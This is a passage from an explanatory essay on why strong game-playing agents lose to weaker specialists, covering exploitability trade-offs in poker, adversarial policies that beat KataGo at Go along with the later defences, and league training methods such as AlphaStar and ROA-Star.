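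The account explains more about losses to specialists. An agent of middling strength should have many opponents at its own level that counter it, and an agent near the top should have few. A strong agent can also lose to a weaker specialist. The proof for Nash clusters shows only that a higher cluster, using its best mixture of agents, does at least as well as a lower one, so a single member of the higher cluster can still lose to a weaker opponent. The simplest version of the theory rules this out by assuming strict layers, where everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one, but real games don't divide so neatly.

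The superhuman Go programs that lost to poor players are consistent with the spinning-top model, but they show that it is hard to tell how high up the top an agent is. The tip is the equilibrium, and a program that some opponent can beat nearly every time is a long way from it, even if the program beats every human champion.

The spinning-top shape also affects training. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated training by starting with a group of the weakest agents and repeatedly replacing the oldest with one that beat the group on average. They always chose the weakest agent that qualified, since training doesn't require a better one. Small groups got stuck in cycles. Groups above a certain size reached the strongest agents in almost all the experiments on real games. Agents that start from random play must pass through the widest part of the spinning top, so they should need the most varied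 opponents. An agent that starts by imitating good players, or that can search ahead, may begin above most of the cycles.

### What it costs to exploit weak opponents

An agent can also lose to strong opponents because its designers chose to have it win more from weak ones. The rock-heavy opponent from earlier throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always throwing paper wins an average of 0.25 a round against this opponent, but would lose 1 a round to an opponent who always throws scissors. Equilibrium play breaks even on average against both.

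A cautious player might play the equilibrium strategy 90% of the time and throw paper the other 10%. This gains a tenth as much as always throwing paper, 0.025, and risks a tenth as much, 0.1. The player can gain twice as much for the same risk by still throwing rock a third of the time but moving 0.1 of probability from scissors to paper. Against the rock-heavy opponent, each throw of paper gains 0.25 on average and each throw of scissors loses 0.25, so the change gains 0.1 × 0.25 from the added paper and the same from the removed scissors, or 0.05 in total.

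| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% always paper, 90% equilibrium | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Move 0.1 from scissors to paper | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Move all of scissors to paper | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The compromise takes more risk than its gain requires. Half of its extra paper replaces rock, which breaks even against this opponent and protects against scissors. The better policy replaces only scissors, the worst throw available. The last two rows show how quickly the tradeoff gets worse. Moving all of scissors to paper earns two thirds of the maximum gain for a third of the maximum risk, and the final third of the gain adds twice as much risk as the first two thirds.

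Restricted Nash response, which Johanson and colleagues proposed for poker, finds such policies automatically. It starts from a model of how the opponent plays and solves a modified game. Before each hand, a hidden random draw forces the opponent to follow the model with probability *p* and otherwise lets it play freely. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is the restricted Nash response. It ranges from an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 to a best response to the model when *p* is 1.

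In the rock-paper-scissors example, the response changes at *p* = 2/3 and *p* = 8/9. Below 2/3, the free opponent can throw enough extra paper and scissors to make the three throws equally common overall, so there's nothing to exploit and the response is the equilibrium strategy. Above 2/3, rock comes up more than a third of the time whatever the free opponent does. Up to 8/9, the response moves all the probability on scissors to paper, and beyond that it throws paper every time. At exactly 2/3, every policy between equal throws and the fourth row of the table is a valid response, including the one that moves 0.1.

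Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same exploitability can gain more from the model than a restricted Nash response. Poker has far more strategies than rock-paper-scissors, so the trade-off between gain and exploitability in poker is a smooth curve instead of a few jumps. The general shape is the same, though, and giving up a little of the gain makes the policy much less exploitable.

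That proof assumes that the model is right. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, modeled a slightly over-aggressive program called Orange from records of its games. As they increased *p*, the responses won more against the model but eventually did much worse against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 recorded games, a higher *p* made the responses riskier and less profitable. Records of Orange playing itself were useless even with a million games, because Orange never entered some situations in self-play and the model's predictions for those situations were guesses. They solved this by letting *p* vary and relying on the model only in situations with enough data.

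### Exploiting weak opponents safely

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that tries to control its risk of being exploited while it plays. The agent starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions. It treats a habit as real only when the counts differ from equilibrium by more than chance would explain. Then it computes restricted responses to the confirmed habits, calculates the exact exploitability of each, and plays one only if its exploitability is within a fixed budget.

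They tested it in Leduc poker against 24 flawed opponents, with 800 hands per match and a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. The gains below come from the last fifth of the hands.

| Method | Average gain, chips a hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Half best response to the model, half equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted responses within the budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |

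The simple mixture has the same fault as the 10% compromise in rock-paper-scissors, on a larger scale. It gains slightly more than the budgeted agent but is nearly 14 times as exploitable. In another test, an opponent faked a weakness, then switched to a best response once the agent began to exploit it. The budgeted agent lost 0.009 chips a hand over the match, while the same agent without a budget lost 1.25.

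The budgeted agent gave up most of its potential winnings for safety, earning only 18% of what was available from these opponents, partly because small habits take a long time to confirm. In a larger version of Leduc poker, against 12 opponents with slight flaws spread throughout their play, the agent confirmed none of them in 800 hands and only four in 5,000. The method also needs an exact best-response calculation for every candidate, which rules out games the size of no-limit hold'em.

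In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) instead train a neural network to adapt. Their agent reads a record of previous hands against the same opponent, and it trains against hand-written weak players as well as past versions of itself. In Leduc poker it won about 1 big blind a hand from weak players, twice as much as a similar agent without the record or the weak training opponents. The researchers report that it did no worse against equilibrium opponents.

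Breaking even against the equilibrium player is only limited evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. Always throwing paper in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even against the equilibrium player, yet its exploitability is 1. Murgoci and colleagues assume that their hand-written weak players never adapt, so training against those players can't teach the agent to recognise a faked weakness. The past versions do adapt and may provide some protection. A test like Li and Huang's, with an opponent that fakes a weakness, would show how much.

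### When is it a defect?

Losing to strong opponents can be worthwhile if the field is weak enough. Suppose a share *q* of your opponents are the rock-heavy kind, and the rest know your policy and play a best response to it. Always throwing paper then averages 0.25*q* − (1 − *q*), which is above zero if *q* is more than 80%. Moving all of the probability on scissors to paper averages above zero when *q* is more than 2/3, and is better than always throwing paper until *q* reaches 8/9. The thresholds 2/3 and 8/9 are the same as before because the modified game in restricted Nash response describes exactly this mixture of opponents. So a developer who knows the field can choose *p* to match it, and a poker team that only wants to win on total bankroll can accept some losses to the leaders.

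The pattern is a defect if the agent could have won as much from weak opponents while losing less to strong ones. The 10% compromise is a small example, since another policy has the same worst case and twice the gain. Overfitting and cycling tend to produce such defects because no part of training compares the risk with the gain.

Kelidari and colleagues made a much larger example by hand in their gin rummy study. In gin rummy, players draw and discard to form sets and runs. A player can end the round by knocking once the cards outside those sets and runs are worth ten points or less, or wait until no such cards remain and declare gin, which earns a bonus. The researchers' expert program knocks as soon as it can. It won 99.5% of its games against random play and 70% against the best agent from earlier self-play. When they changed only its knocking rule, so that it held out for gin, it made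 gin in 96% of games against random play, but its win rate against the best self-play agent fell to 15%.

A random player hardly ever ends the hand first, so waiting for gin carries little risk. A good player knocks while the program is still waiting. Holding out for gin therefore lowered the win rate against the champion by 55 percentage points. It can't have raised the win rate against random play by more than half a point, because the expert was already winning nearly every game. This makes it a poor way to win games against almost any field of opponents. It might make sense against very weak players in a contest that counted points, because gin earns a bonus.

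The learning agents didn't develop the same weakness in training, even when the researchers tried to push them towards it. A reward that favoured gin raised the share of gins against random play to 22%. The agents trained with it won 98.3% of their games against random play, compared with 99.4% for a reward that favoured knocking. Against the expert, the agents made gin in fewer than 1% of games, even when gin paid three times as much as a knock. Kelidari and colleagues conclude that the agents avoid a losing habit. But the expert knocks at the first opportunity, so it may have ended most games before the agents could make gin.

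## How could weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs?

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beats it in almost every game, even though a human novice can beat that opponent. The gin rummy program in the last section lost to a good player because it took a risk that was safe only against bad ones. KataGo plays well against good players, and its weakness appears only against an opponent trained to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes how the researchers found this weakness.

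In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Players can also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

KataGo guides a tree search with a neural network that proposes moves and estimates who will win. The search adds one position at a time and mostly explores promising lines. Each addition is called a visit, and KataGo tends to play the move with the most visits. KataGo learns by self-play, training its network to propose the moves that the search favored and to predict who won.

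KataGo gets stronger with more search, measured in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked, the strongest available in mid-2022, plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond about 128 visits. At 512 visits, they put it more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human. They got these figures by adding up Elo differences between programs, starting from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The exact numbers therefore depend on whether Elo differences can be added this way, but the conclusion that KataGo is superhuman in ordinary games holds even if they are somewhat imprecise.

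### Training an opponent for one victim

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its weights, which anyone can get by downloading the program. They also assumed that KataGo would stay the same throughout, as a released program usually does. Their own program, which they call the adversary, could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The method is close to the one Timbers and colleagues used against their copy of AlphaZero. The adversary has its own search and its own network, which is much smaller than KataGo's. In normal self-play, a program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies. The adversary instead uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learns only from its own moves, so it never learns to imitate KataGo.

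The adversary started from random play, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough. Once it could beat the newest network without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits a move. KataGo's training method also helped. It has the network predict things like who will own each point at the end of the game, so the adversary could learn even from games it lost.

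### Winning by passing

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Its play looks absurd, because it secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends.

The adversary wins these games because of how the computer counts the score, much as the exploiter trained by Timbers and colleagues beat AlphaZero. An empty area belongs to a player only if the other player has no stones bordering it. The adversary's corner counts in full, but its stray stones keep most of KataGo's much larger area from counting. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move before passing, its network predicted an average win of about 135 points, when it was one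 move away from losing by 86.

KataGo would have won under human scoring, so some people suspected that it was passing early because its developers had designed it to play politely against humans. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off all the options for human-style play. They add that KataGo had trained on several sets of rules, including the ones used in these games, and always received the current rules as input. According to KataGo's creator, David Wu, between a few percent and 20% of the training data used this type of scoring.

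That answers the objection that KataGo was misconfigured. But the first attack did depend on the scoring rules, and it was fragile in other ways. When KataGo searched 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, although it was 88% if the adversary also simulated KataGo's search. At 32 visits, the adversary could no longer win. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

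Another adversary learned to exploit this patch by setting up standoffs, called seki, and waiting. Whoever moves first in a seki loses stones, so both players should leave it alone, but a program that isn't allowed to pass eventually has to move in one.

### Capturing a ring of stones

The researchers repeated their training against the patched KataGo and got a very different adversary. It wins by capturing a large group, so its wins don't depend on the scoring rules.

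The adversary starts by placing a small block of stones in one part of the board, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones and apparently kills. Elsewhere the adversary plays close to the edges and lets KataGo dominate the centre. Then, over a hundred moves or more, it builds a loose wall around the outside of the ring. KataGo mostly doesn't respond, since it is far ahead and its ring looks safe. Once the ring is trapped between the "dead" block inside and the wall outside, the adversary fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it. The capture is usually large enough to decide the game.

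In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary started its inner block on move 20 and its outer wall on move 74. Up to move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The researchers' Go expert thought that even someone with a few months' experience might have found that move. In a typical game, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

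The patch wasn't to blame, because the adversary did equally well against the original KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. The adversary used 600 visits throughout, and giving it more didn't help. Training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because the late games against a deep-searching KataGo took a lot of computing power. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

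According to Wu, KataGo's network evaluates a group by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, that information can circulate, and the network may count the same liberties several times, which makes the group look very safe. The researchers found some support for this by comparing pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, enough to break the ring in one of them. The best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This shows that the ring itself causes the misjudgement, but not that double-counting is the reason.

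### Who else can use the attack, and against whom?

The adversary is a bad player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. The team also ran it for a month on KGS, a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and finished at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It was at a slight disadvantage in these games because its search still modeled its opponents as KataGo.

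The adversary can also beat programs it never trained against, though rarely. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both running enough search to be superhuman. A 17-kyu player would normally have no chance against either program, and the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

Humans have transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to set up the ring without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on KGS at the time, a bot with no connection to the team. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. With that lead, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits too. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo,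 Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

A human can adapt the plan to different programs, which is strong evidence that the weakness is general and doesn't depend on memorising an exact sequence of moves. The attack still takes some skill, because the attacker has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. The adversary managed this against KataGo after a million games of practice, even though it generally plays at a beginner's level.

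### What more search can and can't fix

A program with unlimited search would never make a mistake, so a faster computer might solve the problem. Pelrine tested this on ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had made a move that lost its last chance to win. With 50,000 visits it chose a correct move in five of them, and with 500,000 in eight.

But those games came from an early adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against far more search, and its traps were harder to see. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came about 8.4 moves before the ring could be captured, compared with 6.4 for the early adversary. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the saving move in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

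More search therefore helps against a fixed attack, but an attacker who trains against the deeper search can recover much of the advantage. The search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it corrects the network's error only when it looks far enough ahead to find the ring's capture, and the network does little to steer it there.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began defending it in December 2022. Wu picked positions from the adversary's games, added similar positions in which the group was safer or weaker, and started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from them. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of ring. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won only 5.9% of games against a KataGo network without search and none of 400 against the same network with search. But after more training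 against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two defences of their own. They measured how well each defence resisted the attack it was meant to stop and an adversary trained specifically to break it. The table also includes the result from May 2023.

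| Program attacked | Defence | Earlier attack wins | New attack wins | New attack wins, deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 5.9% without search | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Training on ring positions | 0% | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Training on ring positions and newer attacks | 3% at 4,096 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
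| Modified KataGo, January 2024 | Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| New program, January 2024 | Different type of network | 2.5% at 512 | | 78% at 65,536 |

All the attacks in the two right-hand columns capture rings. The rings vary in size, location and the shape of the stones inside, but a human can deal with them all equally easily by capturing the stones inside before the ring runs out of liberties. A defended network can apparently learn to handle one kind of ring without learning to handle others.

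Each KataGo network faced a different adversary, so the rising win rates don't mean that KataGo was getting weaker. The adversary that won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits won only 35% against the December 2023 network, which it hadn't trained against. It started from the adversary of May 2023, and the extra training took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the network it attacked, or 9% counting all its earlier training.

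Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, apparently to capture one back. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more deeply. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack and from the newest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attack was winning none of 200 games.

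For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. In each defensive round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. After nine defensive rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries nearly every time if it had at least moderate search, but the ninth adversary still beat it. That adversary had trained throughout the process, so the researchers also trained a new one, starting from an early version of the original adversary that hadn't yet discovered rings. The new adversary still found a ring attack. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how this adversary first gets KataGo to make well-connected shapes called bamboo joints, which then become part of the ring. The adversary won 81% of games against KataGo at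 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

Nine rounds of defensive training made KataGo harder for a new attacker to beat, at least with deep search. The training also weakened it in normal games, where the original KataGo beat the defended version 66% of the time when both had 4,096 visits. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defensive training, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run.

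The third defence was a new type of network. KataGo and the other programs that had lost to ring attacks used convolutional networks, or probably did in the case of two commercial programs. These networks build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that they learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. The researchers therefore trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals, and *Vision transformer* estimates that it is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

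The transformer lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it, even at 65,536 visits, which is good evidence that convolution isn't the only cause of the weakness. The result is weaker evidence about how easy such programs are to attack, because the transformer had far less training than KataGo, and adapting the adversary took almost three quarters as much computing power as training the transformer. Without adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of games, but that was at 512 visits, where the transformer plays well below its best.

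The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. That same month, KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues didn't attack. It's therefore an open question how well the KataGo networks of 2025 and 2026 would hold up against a newly trained adversary, and the 56% and 75% in the table apply only to the networks tested.

### One missing concept, or a general flaw?

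One reading of these results is that KataGo is missing a single concept. Self-play never trained it to judge rings, because rings are rare in normal games. Go programs have had gaps like this before. KataGo had trouble with ladders, which are long zigzag chases that beginners learn in their first lessons, so its developers wrote a separate routine that checks whether the chase will work and passes the result to the network. They dealt with some errors in counting liberties in a similar way.

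The other reading is that any network trained by self-play will have such gaps, and that if one is fixed, the attacker will just look for another. The premature passes and the gifts of two stones are unrelated to rings. During training, the original adversary also went through a stage of capturing large groups that mostly weren't rings. Wang and colleagues also found that an attack on one version of KataGo often did badly against another, which suggests that different versions have different weaknesses.

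The results at deep search support the first reading more than the headlines do. Premature passing stopped working at 32 visits, the early captures failed at 4,096, and the gift attack also became less effective with more search. Only ring attacks have beaten a superhuman KataGo that searches deeply. This may be partly because most of the later adversaries started from one that already attacked rings, so nobody has looked as hard for other attacks. But the adversary that started without ring attacks also ended up using them.

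Even if rings are KataGo's only serious weakness, its failure to overcome them is a problem for learned policies in general. After a year and a half of training on examples, it had learned to resist particular attacks but not a rule that humans pick up quickly. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is at fault, since a program that plays only against itself is rarely pushed into strange positions. A shortage of examples seems a less likely cause, because nearly a fifth of KataGo's games in the nine-round defence were against a ring attacker. But each round used only one attacker, which favoured one kind of ring, so a more varied set of attackers might have worked better.

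A reader of *Beyond the Board*, an Alignment Forum summary of the same project, had blamed convolution but withdrew that idea after the transformer lost. He now thought the newer attacks looked like a horizon problem, in which the disaster lies too many moves ahead for the network to detect. That fits the longer traps that the adversary learned to set for deeper searches. But it can't fully explain the ring attack, because breaking the ring changes KataGo's evaluation even when the best moves stay the same.

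Attacks on the defended networks seem to take more computing time. Wang and colleagues guessed from the trend in their results that reaching a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 days on a single graphics processor. The original adversary had reached 94% after about 1,200 days. They thought it plausible that much more defensive training could make attacking KataGo take too much computing time to be practical. A year later, the newest adversary reached 75% against a stronger network after about 3,700 days in all, so KataGo still seemed far from that point in 2024.

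### What a matchup table would have shown

Before the attack, a matchup table of Go programs and top professionals would have shown KataGo at or near the top and would not have revealed this weakness. According to the estimated ratings, the best human would win about 2% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, so its worst-case score against humans would have been about 98%, with no surprising losses. Strong players have no reason to build a wall around a ring while they fall hopelessly behind, so their games never tested KataGo's judgement of rings. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none had exploited the weakness.

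Adding the adversary to the table would reveal the problem, because KataGo's worst-case score at 4,096 visits would fall to about 3%. The adversary's other results would show that it is a specialist. It beats KataGo, KataGo has a higher estimated rating than ELF OpenGo, and ELF OpenGo beat the adversary in 137 of 142 games, so the three programs form a loop. A novice who beats the adversary would form another loop with it and KataGo.

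A very simple player could have exposed the passing weakness years earlier. The researchers tested a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through its training against an opponent that placed stones at random and answered a pass with a pass whenever that won the game. Without search, KataGo lost every game. Few people would think to test a professional-level network this way. But none of the simple players the researchers tried did well once the patch had stopped KataGo from passing early, so they needed a trained opponent to find the ring attack.

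## Which training methods reduce the collapse, and by how much?

Training KataGo against its attackers helped it resist them, but new attackers still beat it. A remedy can raise an agent's average result, and even its worst result against known opponents, without protecting it from an exploiter trained against the finished agent. Mathieu and colleagues note that an equilibrium strategy would get the best possible robustness score if the reference opponents included every strategy. Real reference sets are tiny, so it matters which opponents they contain and whether anyone has also trained a new exploiter against the agent.

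### How AlphaStar's league works

Much of the work on this problem in large games builds on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), agents trained by self-play tend to forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves, and even training against a mixture of all past versions didn't produce strong agents. League training adds exploiters, which only need to expose an agent's flaws, not beat every opponent. The article compares this to practising with friends.

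*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the method in detail. Every agent starts as a copy of a network that imitates human players. Twelve agents then learn at the same time, and each regularly adds a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent.

| Role | Number | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Return to the imitation network |
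|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, with older and easier versions while it is losing badly | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time |

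A main exploiter is trained to find a weakness in the current main agents. When it finds one or runs out of time (just under a day at AlphaStar's speed of about 50,000 steps a second), a copy of it joins the league and it restarts from the imitation network, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness. The main agents keep what they have learned and must now play against the saved copy too. League exploiters are trained to find strategies that no saved player can beat, even if those strategies have obvious weaknesses.

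The league also needs a rule for choosing opponents. If agent *A* chose among saved players at random, it would waste many games on players it always beats. Prioritised fictitious self-play instead picks opponent *B* with probability

*f*(P(*A* beats *B*)) / Σ *f*(P(*A* beats *C*)),

where the sum runs over every candidate *C*. The usual choice is *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*, which gives the most weight to the opponents that beat *A* most often. A larger *p* concentrates the games on the hardest of them.

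With opponents chosen at random, agent X from the invented tournament would play a quarter of its training games against the two strong agents. Under the rule with *p* = 1, each strong agent gets a weight of 0.9 and each weak agent 0.02, so X would play 94% of its games against the strong agents. The rule also increases training against specialists. The champion that beats 99 ordinary opponents 80% of the time and always loses to one exploiter would meet the exploiter in 1% of its games under random choice, 5% with *p* = 1 and 20% with *p* = 2.

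Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average. But an agent learns little from opponents that always beat it, so main exploiters and struggling main agents use *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents of about equal strength.

### What each part of the league contributes

To measure the effect of each part, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments on one map with one race, or playable faction. They rated the resulting agents against a fixed set of test opponents. Without any exploiters, four ways of choosing opponents gave these ratings:

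| Opponents in training | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritised past versions | 1540 |
| Self-play only | 1519 |
| Prioritised past versions only | 1273 |
| All past versions equally | 1143 |

The mixture did much better than self-play against its own past versions, though their Elo ratings were close. The mixture led by 21 points, which means winning about 52% of games by the paper's approximation (AlphaStar's ratings use a different scale from chess). The researchers also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions, averaged over training. It was 46% for self-play and about 70% for the mixture, so on average the self-play agent was losing more than half its games to some earlier version of itself.

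Training against all past versions equally gave the lowest rating. In theory, this method eventually reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but these runs lasted only 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of AlphaStar's full training.

Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agent's rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. The total gain of 284 points means winning about 76% of games against the agent trained without exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues by relative population performance, which is one league's win rate against another when each plays its best mixture of members, as in a Nash equilibrium. Scores ranged from 6% to 62% depending on which kinds of agent the league contained.

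The test opponents were 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies and 40 early agents from the full league, half of them league exploiters. Testing against these opponents makes the Elo gain better evidence than a rating within one training run. But none of them had trained against the agents being tested, so the gain doesn't show how the tested agents would do against a new exploiter.

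Human data had a bigger effect than the exploiters. An agent trained without human data was rated 149 instead of 1540. StarCraft has so many possible actions that random exploration almost never finds a working strategy, and this limits exploiters as much as main agents.

### Did AlphaStar run out of weaknesses?

Over the 44 days of full training, the main exploiters did worse and worse against the main agents, while the main agents improved against the 17 fixed strategies. Vinyals and colleagues take both as signs of growing robustness. The main agents also mostly beat their own older versions. The whole league had about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

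The final agents then played on StarCraft's official online ladder and were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. They used anonymous accounts and played 30 games with each race, so their opponents couldn't study them. Vinyals and colleagues say this test doesn't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play.

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Grandmasters (players in the top league) easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies in the published ladder games. One was the Cannon Rush, building cannons next to the opponent's base early in the game. A cannon rush had also been among the 17 test strategies, so an agent can evidently do well against a trained imitation of a strategy and still lose to a person who uses it well.

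The exploiters may also have declined because they were no longer good enough at finding weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suspected this after they repeated AlphaStar's training on a smaller scale and saw the same decline. An exploiter that restarts from the imitation network has limited time to catch up with a main agent that never restarts, so its failure may be due as much to a weak search as to a robust main agent. The failed attacks on chess agents were hard to interpret for the same reason.

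### Leagues with less computing power

The exploiters' handicap gets worse with less computing power. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's league but generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and trained on them at 1/30. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few kinds of unit.

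In *TStarBot-X*, training exploiters for as many steps as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days per attempt and left the league with too few opponents. Exploiters trained for fewer steps couldn't catch up with the main agent. The paper describes several new kinds of exploiter that need less time. Specific exploiters start from one of six imitation networks, each tuned on human games that feature a particular unit or tactic. Adaptive evolutionary exploiters continue from an earlier exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent.

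The researchers also tried continuing training from the strongest exploiter. When each attempt was too short, this filled the league with similar attackers and destabilised the main agent. More exploiters don't necessarily make an agent more robust, because several copies of one attack can skew training towards that attack, much as copies of a weak opponent distort an Elo rating.

After 57 days of training on 144 graphics processors, the final agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, two of them Grandmasters. That is a good average result, but no player played more than 13 games, so the matches provide little evidence about the agents' worst-case performance.

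In ROA-Star, Huang and colleagues gave most exploiters a specific strategy to follow, taken from 193 they had extracted from human games. Some exploiters started from the current main agent and refined a strategy that already worked well for it. Others had to learn, step by step, strategies that the main agent carried out badly. The researchers also trained agents to predict what the opponent was building out of sight, and rewarded them for scouting when it improved the prediction.

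The ROA-Star researchers trained ROA-Star and their own version of AlphaStar for ten days each with the same computing power. They then tested both main agents against every saved agent from the two leagues, with 100 games per pairing.

| | AlphaStar method | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst-case score | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

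The worst-case score rose three times as much as the average. Some of that gain must reflect greater general strength. The AlphaStar agent faced the agents that ROA-Star's league produced, including its much stronger main agents, and might have lost heavily to those even without a particular weakness. Each main agent had also trained against many opponents from its own league but none from the other league.

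Huang and colleagues tested opponent prediction on its own, which makes the result easier to interpret. They compared AlphaStar's method with and without prediction and scouting against four agents that followed fixed strategies. The average win rate rose from 43.5% to 56.5%, and the lowest win rate against any of the four rose from 22% to 52%. The largest gain was against a strategy using Stalkers, a mobile ranged unit, while the other three win rates rose by 6 to 10 points. Knowing what the opponent is building seems to help most against the strategy the agent handled worst.

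Huang and colleagues also came closer than other StarCraft researchers to testing whether people could exploit an agent. After ROA-Star had trained for 50 days, three professionals each played it 20 times, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch replays during the breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star beat one professional 12–8 and tied 10–10 with the other two.

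The researchers conclude that nobody found a strategy that kept beating ROA-Star. But they also report that it was ahead of all three players at first and that its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Two of the professionals finished level after falling behind, so they must have won most of their later games. The top-ranked player the researchers invited, herO, also lost his first best-of-three match 2–0 and won the second 2–1. There were few games, but the professionals seem to have been learning to beat the agent when the tests ended.

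### The same league with a different agent

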